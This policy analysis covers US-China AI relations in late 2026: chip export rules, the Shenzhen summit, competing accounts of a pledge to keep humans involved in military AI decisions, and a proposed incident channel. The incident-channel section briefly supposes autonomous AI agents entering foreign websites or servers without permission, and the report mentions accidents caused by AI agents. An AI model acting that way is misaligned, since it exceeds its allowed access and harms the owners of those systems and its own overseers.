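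BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. A factory outside the United States must generally treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer qualifies in another way. BIS wants to catch Chinese designers who order chips through an innocent-looking company. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who can't qualify automatically.

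In November the bureau also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from its regulations, including the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the strongest closed models. That requirement was the only standing rule written to control such models. The administration used a private letter to control two Anthropic models in June and can still send another, but developers have no published threshold to plan around.

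### Whether BIS had the power

BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity over the internet wasn't exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale says BIS then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control this kind of access, but Congress still hasn't passed the bill.

BIS relies on the hardware to get around this. In BIS's view, a data centre that switches its chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one has made a "transfer", and the law lets BIS regulate transfers. This argument is more persuasive than claiming that every rented hour of computing is an export. It is strongest for new shipments, where BIS can attach conditions before the chips leave, and weaker for a foreign company that bought its chips years ago without conditions.

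BIS called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and the claim has some merit. In January, BIS had already required companies applying to sell H200s to list any remote users in China and seven other places, according to the Federal Register (2026). It also maintains that a licence was already required when a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power.

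### Treasury against Commerce

BIS announced that it was issuing a rule written "by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally say publicly that someone else wrote their rules. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Bessent had made the split public a few days earlier. He said he was frustrated by delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a machine-compiled digest of news reports. Asked on CNBC in May about H200 sales, Bessent had said that he had no knowledge of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to Commerce, but by November his own department was directing chip policy.

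Nvidia's troubles added to the pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after *The New York Times* reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and Beijing called the accusations a smear. Bessent said the matter did not come up when Trump met Xi.

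On the day BIS released the rule, reporters asked Trump about the divisions in his administration. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he answered. The remark seems inconsistent with the timing of the rule. He may have been thinking of tougher limits on direct chip sales, which he had reportedly put off, and may have considered the renting of chips in Malaysia a smaller matter. In Washington on 20 November, Bessent played down the divisions and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

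This was awkward for Beijing because the American official who wanted to discuss shared AI risks was also the one whose department had just cut Chinese developers off from rented chips. Chinese officials could complain about the rule directly to the person responsible, but they could not easily treat it as an isolated act by Commerce.

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The foreign ministry also objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times (2026) that the United States needed to take "concrete steps" to undo the damage. Washington pressed ahead two days later. It is unclear whether Beijing had carried out its threat by early December.

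### An hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump's opening remarks covered trade, farm sales and Iran, and he told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Interpreting took up much of the hour, so the leaders can't have spent more than a few minutes on AI.

The Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Xi said the two countries should communicate more about the "security risks" of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as something Xi urged, whereas it says that "the two sides agreed" on an action plan for the wider relationship. Global Times has the same sentence with "safety risks" instead of "security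 risks", since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

Xi had said nearly the same thing about human control at the White House in September, so the sentence is poor evidence that anything new happened in Shenzhen. It also doesn't mention weapons, so "human control" could mean an officer's control over a drone or humanity's control over machines much smarter than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was worried about the second when he wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

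Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At a White House news conference the next day, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards but that "whoever wins SI wins", Global Times (2026) reported, citing CBS News. He added that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres overseas, although BIS had just exempted American companies from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries.

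Bessent was the one who connected the agreement to weapons. On 20 November he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be "involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He ranked the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

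No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, VOA reported.

| Account | What it describes | Mentions military AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi urges both countries to keep AI under human control | No |
| Trump on NBC, 19 November | Both leaders think minimal guardrails are good | No |
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Both leaders agree that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions | Yes |
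| Trump's news conference, 20 November | The two countries could set safeguards together | No |

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen and issued a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision would have fitted well there, and would have extended the 2024 Lima understanding to Russia. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* doesn't list AI among the declaration's subjects. Putin told reporters that the three leaders broadly agreed on the need to pay attention to security threats from AI, which is vaguer than anything Bessent described.

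Most likely, Xi repeated his line about human control, Trump agreed, and one or both of them said something about weapons. Bessent may then have put it more precisely than they did. It's also possible that Xi accepted Bessent's exact wording and Chinese officials left it out because they hadn't cleared it with the military. Outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart, so Bessent's account is fair evidence that the leaders discussed military AI but weak evidence of what China promised.

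### What "major" and "involved" could mean

In one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in scope. He said first that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers a drone choosing which truck to hit. The last covers only the start of an operation, so it would allow software to choose every target after a general ordered an invasion.

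The word "major" plainly covers a strike on an aircraft carrier. It seems to exclude defensive systems that have to act faster than people can, such as the guns on many warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Neither navy is going to give those up. But the size of an action is a poor guide to its danger. If an autonomous Chinese patrol boat sank a small Philippine supply ship in the South China Sea, the engagement would be minor by military standards, yet it could bring in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines.

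Many small actions can also add up to a large one. If 500 drones each attack one radar or fuel truck, no single decision is major, but the attacks together could disable an air force. A sensible definition would apply to the operation as a whole. It would also have to make clear whether it covers cyberattacks, which can shut down a port without any weapons being fired.

"Involved" is even more elastic. A person might choose each target, approve targets that software suggests, watch with the power to stop an attack, or simply press the button that starts the system. The second of these sounds safe until the numbers get large. If software proposes 300 targets an hour to one officer, he has:

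3,600 seconds ÷ 300 = 12 seconds for each

In that time he can confirm that the screen shows something, but he can't check whether it is a school. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war. He said the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents, and a careful human check slows those decisions. He also thought researchers had not yet worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

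### Lima and the Pentagon's directive

The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, covers much more than the one reached in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also apply to missiles, ships and aircraft that the two militaries might use against each other. The evidence for it is weaker, because only one American official announced it, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

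The Shenzhen understanding may also be weaker than the Lima one on nuclear weapons. Both apply to a nuclear attack, which is certainly a major military action, but a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. If American officials want to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, they should keep the Lima wording for nuclear weapons rather than use Bessent's.

The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, which defined them as weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban them, but it requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against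 fast attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

Under that policy, a commander may exercise human judgment hours before a weapon strikes. For example, he could send a drone to search a defined area for enemy radars and attack any it finds. He chooses the weapon, the area and the kind of target, but not the specific radar it hits. He is clearly "involved" in Bessent's sense, so American forces could probably comply with the understanding without cancelling any weapons.

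| | Lima, 2024 | Pentagon directive, 2023 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Major" military actions |
| The human's part | Control of the decision | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | Involvement |
| Who stands behind it | Both governments, in separate texts | The United States, as an order to its own forces | One American official, speaking for both leaders |

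China wouldn't have to give up much either. In 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by features that included the lack of any human control from start to finish and the inability to stop the weapon once it was running. Hardly any weapon that a military would want to buy fits that description. Both governments could sincerely agree with Bessent's sentence and still build very similar drones.

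Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The administration's dispute with the company suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep more freedom than Bessent's first formula, which had people involved in "any" decision, would allow. But officials may have objected mainly to a supplier dictating terms.

### Why it would be hard to check

A drone that a pilot flies by radio can look exactly like one that finds its own targets. The difference is in the software, so inspectors would face the same problem as with the Lima promise. If a drone keeps manoeuvring and attacking in battle after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably choosing its targets itself, though it might only be following a route programmed before take-off. This evidence also comes too late to prevent the drone from being used.

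Weapons could also keep protected records of who approved each attack and when. After an accident, one government could show the relevant part to the other. But the records would reveal how that government's forces find targets, and it would be tempted to share only the ones that made it look good.

Both leaders have a personal reason to keep the Lima promise, but they have less incentive to keep a similar promise about conventional weapons. Jamming makes remote control unreliable, so an army whose drones can work alone has an advantage. Each side would suspect the other of cheating, and in a long war would probably be right. A narrower promise might therefore be worth more, such as keeping people in charge of any weapon near the other country's ships and aircraft in peacetime. The two militaries watch each other closely when their forces are near each other, and would notice odd behaviour.

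American and Chinese officers already have meetings where they could discuss military AI. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. The Korea Times mentions talks about unsafe encounters between the two forces, but not about AI. It also says the memorandum on accident prevention that China announced in September was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was conciliatory in public, saying on 1 December that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China and was not "pursuing the strangulation" of it.

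### How dangerous Chinese models are

Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. In the same interview, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. AsiaOne does not report any evidence he gave for this claim.

Some public evidence supports him. CAISI's tests that summer suggested that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could both help attackers, and their developers can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded the models. Attackers have also used a Chinese model in at least one well-documented case. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to hackers from Russian military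 intelligence.

The attackers in the Ukrainian case used Qwen, a Chinese model, to write simple commands for collecting files and system information. Many other models, including open American ones, could have written those commands, so the case doesn't show that such attacks depend on Chinese models. The suspected Chinese state hackers in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report used Claude, and the serious accidents of July 2026 also came from American systems. The best Chinese models can fairly be called dangerous, but by CAISI's published measures, the best American models are better at hacking and have stronger safeguards.

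Bessent's remedy is more doubtful than his diagnosis. A lead helps defenders if they use the better model to find a flaw and everyone repairs it before attackers have a similar model. In April he put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. A large bank with Treasury's help may finish its repairs in that time, but a small hospital with ten-year-old equipment probably won't. The lead also does nothing about a Chinese model already on thousands of computers.

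His claim at least fits the incident channel. If a gang in a third country used Kimi K3 to attack an American power company, Washington might blame Beijing because the model was Chinese. A quick answer from China could prevent that mistake, and a quick answer from the United States could do the same after an accident with OpenAI's agents.

### The dialogue in December

The White House had promised an exchange "by November 2026", as Berkowitz reported in September, and Beijing had promised one in November. It is unconfirmed whether officials held it, and there is no confirmed date, list of participants or result. It is also unclear whether either government counts the few minutes the presidents spent on AI in Shenzhen as the exchange. Either could, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue.

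The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a channel for notifying each other of incidents, and calls its scope and operation unclear. This wording is more cautious than the September texts, in which both governments announced that they had agreed to a channel.

Experts who spoke to VOA in October disagreed about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggested that it should apply whenever an autonomous agent enters websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would require an American company to report an agent that had entered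 a Chinese server even if it did no damage. Officials would get fewer calls under the narrower trigger Chan expected, but they might not learn of an intrusion until after the hospital had shut down. Triolo's trigger is better for preventing a crisis, because the victim may notice the intrusion long before anyone knows how much harm it will do.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report incidents at home, and then find technical staff to run the line. The Super Intelligence Force could propose such a requirement in the United States, but its report isn't due until about February.

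Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that neither country wants to accept limits because American companies are ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they produced working arrangements that could settle disputes without the presidents.

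The two countries made some visible progress on trade but none on chips. The new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, and planned a working group on agriculture. Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

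By 3 December the presidents were preparing to meet for the fourth time that year, at the mid-December G20 summit in Miami. Unresolved issues included the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Neither government had announced another AI agreement for them to sign there.
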